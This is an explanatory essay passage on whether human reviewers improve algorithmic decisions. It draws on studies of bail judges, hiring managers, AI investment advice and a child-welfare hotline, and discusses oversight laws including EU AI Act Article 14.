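This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the AI approves payments, and 5% of those it approves are fraudulent. Each fraud costs the bank £1,000, while blocking a genuine payment costs £100 in staff time and lost business. Without a reviewer, 100 approved payments cost the bank £5,000. With a reviewer, two frauds get through (£2,000) and 4.75 genuine payments are blocked (£475), which costs £2,475 in total. Review halves the loss even though it lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.25%. It is worth paying for if it costs less than about £25 per payment.

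The better the AI, the greater this difference in cost has to be:

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Correct decisions spoiled per 100 cases | Change in accuracy | Review breaks even if a missed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 points | 0.75 times a wrong reversal |
| 5% | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 points | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 0.6 | 4.95 | −4.35 points | 8 times |
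| 0.1% | 0.06 | 5.0 | −4.9 points | 83 times |

### Bail judges and missing outcomes

Real reviewers' performance is hard to measure because researchers often can't observe what would have happened without an override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addressed this problem for bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant goes free until trial. The study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, then recommended release or detention. The judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

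The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant misses a court date or gets arrested again. This gives a clear measure of success, but only for the defendants a judge releases, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have turned up in court. Depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about everyone in detention, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

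The researchers got round this by using the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. This meant the judges saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants, of whom 13% commit misconduct, and another releases 90%, of whom 14% do. Extending the line through these points to a 100% release rate suggests that 15% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released.

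Angelova and colleagues fitted a line of this kind to the results of all 62 judges, then did the same for defendants below each of a range of risk-score cutoffs. This let them estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges would not look inaccurate just for being lenient.

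The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone, which suggests that the people they detained were no more likely to commit misconduct than the people they released.

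These results assume that the lines hold up to a release rate of 100%. As a check, the researchers extended each line only to the release rate of the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the judges did not seem to be pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence.

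The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm alone. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did and used the information it had in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to unrelated events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

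Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so the difference was not just luck. A court might therefore do better by reserving overrides for judges with a good record. It would need a lot of data, though, since even this study could not reliably rate individual judges. Years of experience would not be a useful substitute, because they did not predict which judges did better.

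### Exceptions in hiring and investing

Employers have a similar problem with missing outcomes, because they don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms, because workers spent several weeks in paid training and many left within about three months.

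Workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, so the test improved on the managers' unaided choices. But managers often made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow when one rated green was available. For each of 445 managers, the researchers measured exceptions as a share of the maximum possible. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time than those hired by colleagues at the same location with similar applicants.

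The researchers estimated what the managers had missed by looking at applicants who were passed over at first but hired in a later month. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. Instead, when a manager had hired a red applicant first, the greens who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

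The firms' records did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have ignored the test. But the main result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this was less likely. The managers don't seem to have chosen less loyal but more productive workers either. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, was no higher under managers who made more exceptions. The study doesn't show how a firm would have done by always following the test, and Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

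Investment is unusual in that researchers can see how rejected choices turn out, because share prices are public. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman of an AI investment adviser built on ChatGPT models. In 3,141 conversations between February and June 2024, the AI recommended 4,535 portfolios, and investors bought about a tenth of them.

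The study measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates. Two portfolios that both earn 6 points more than a savings account have ratios of 0.50 and 0.40 if their returns fluctuate by 12 and 15 points. Over two quarters, each extra message from an investor was associated with a 2.1% lower ratio, and naming a particular share with a 9.5% lower one. Investors pushed the AI towards fewer shares and towards those that had recently risen, which added risk without raising returns. The portfolios they bought had lower ratios than those they ignored.

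People who write more messages may differ from others in how much risk they want, so the comparison between investors doesn't prove that the messages caused the worse results. But the last portfolio in a long conversation also did worse than the first, and both portfolios came from the same investor's conversation. Financially sophisticated investors avoided the loss from naming shares, but not the losses from sending more messages or from choosing among the AI's portfolios. Investors made the AI's recommendations worse even though the AI wasn't an outstanding adviser. After two quarters, the portfolios ranked in the middle of a group of five large index-tracking funds.

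### When the score itself was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline did much better at resisting an algorithm's mistakes. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a program gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. The highest-risk reports were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

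The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the program wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. The recalculated scores gave them a standard for every report, including those nobody had investigated.

Staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The staff's suspicions therefore seem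 to have been right, rather than matching a recalculated score by chance.

The staff did take the program into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. The share of investigations that led to a new case or joined an existing one rose from 37% to 44%. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether staff would have beaten a program with correct data, so the study shows protection against a fault rather than synergy. Staff also still investigated most of the reports that were mistakenly given the mandatory label, so the protection was incomplete. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

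### What good reviewers had

The hotline staff could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves. Much of what this gave them was a correct version of the data the program was supposed to use, rather than information its designers had left out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A reviewer who sees only the data the AI received can't catch errors of this kind. The best bail judges also seem to have relied on information from outside the algorithm. But extra information doesn't guarantee success, since the hiring managers had interviews and CVs and still tended to make poor exceptions.

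De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also mattered that the staff had time to examine the records and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. People who start the job with a score on the screen may never develop the same skill. The bail judges had much less time. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. But the best judges worked under the same conditions, so lack of time can't fully explain why their colleagues did worse.

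Reviewers can correct a decision only if they have the authority to change it. But the judges, managers and investors all had that authority, and most of them used it badly. The county's requirement that a supervisor approve overrides might have filtered out weak ones, but no one tested this.

Feedback probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to find out which exceptions had worked. Bail judges may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they never learn which detained defendants would have caused no trouble. This one-sided feedback may be why some became harsher after a shocking case. The laboratory studies of feedback and the Swedish mammography trial also suggest that people use an AI better when they learn the right answers.

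### Rules that require oversight

Many laws allow governments to use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidelines. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can get round this by having someone approve the decisions without checking them. Others let officials use their discretion, or require their involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the term.

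Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow some bad recommendations and reject good ones. For example, London police officers overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system threefold. The second is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty system look safe and gives an agency a reason to adopt it. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision can take the blame, while the managers and suppliers who chose the system escape it.

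Green gives the example of a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges to notice the score's errors. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. But a score is only worth consulting if it can change a sentence, in which case its errors matter.

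Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Green would also have agencies improve or stop using a system that officials must often overrule because it is inaccurate or ignores something important. The argument is a sound objection to substituting oversight for testing. It is less convincing as a general claim that people can't correct algorithms, since the hotline staff did so in a study Green acknowledges. The later bail results support the argument for most judges, but not for the best ones.

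The European Union has made oversight a legal requirement in Article 14 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which covers "high-risk" systems. Companies must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
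- interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work.

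These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

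Article 14 includes several of the conditions that helped the hotline staff, such as the power to override and the ability to spot faults. But it doesn't require anyone to show that the reviewers improve decisions. It warns against relying on AI too much but not against overruling it too often, which was the more damaging mistake among bail judges and hiring managers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the duty to make reviewers aware of over-reliance falls mainly on the companies that supply AI, although the cause may lie in how an employer has organised the work.

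### Accountability and rare failures

Someone could accept most of Green's evidence and still want a person to have the final say, so that somebody can be held accountable for the decision. Average accuracy doesn't measure this benefit.

However, accountability can affect decisions in unexpected ways. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges became 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, possibly because the recommendation protected them from blame if the defendant reoffended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Public pressure made these judges more cautious, but misconduct hardly changed, so their decisions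 were no more accurate.

Oversight may also prevent rare disasters. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Of these, 99 are ordinary mistakes that do one unit of harm each, and one does 1,000 units. The reviewer from the first example would correct 60 mistakes but introduce 495 ordinary ones, so accuracy would fall from 99% to about 94.7%. But on average the reviewer would prevent about 659 units of harm and cause 495, so review would still be worthwhile before counting the cost of 10,000 checks.

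That benefit depends on the reviewer catching the disaster as reliably as other mistakes. If the reviewer had a 40% chance of catching it instead of 60%, review would do slightly more harm than good. Reviewers might catch disasters more often if the disasters are obvious, or less often if they have stopped paying attention after thousands of correct answers. The bail and hiring studies can't resolve this because they measured average results, not rare catastrophes.

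When a fault affects many decisions, people can also protect against it without reviewing every case. Suppose an AI normally makes mistakes in 5% of cases. An auditor who investigates 200 randomly chosen decisions each month would expect to find about 10 mistakes. If a fault raised the error rate to 20%, the auditor would find about 40, far more than chance could explain, and could stop the system. The audit wouldn't overturn any correct decisions, but it would miss a single disastrous mistake and would work only where someone can establish the right answers. The hotline staff reduced the harm from the faulty scores case by case, apparently without realising that the program had a fault. Regularly comparing the program's data with the county's records could have revealed the fault.
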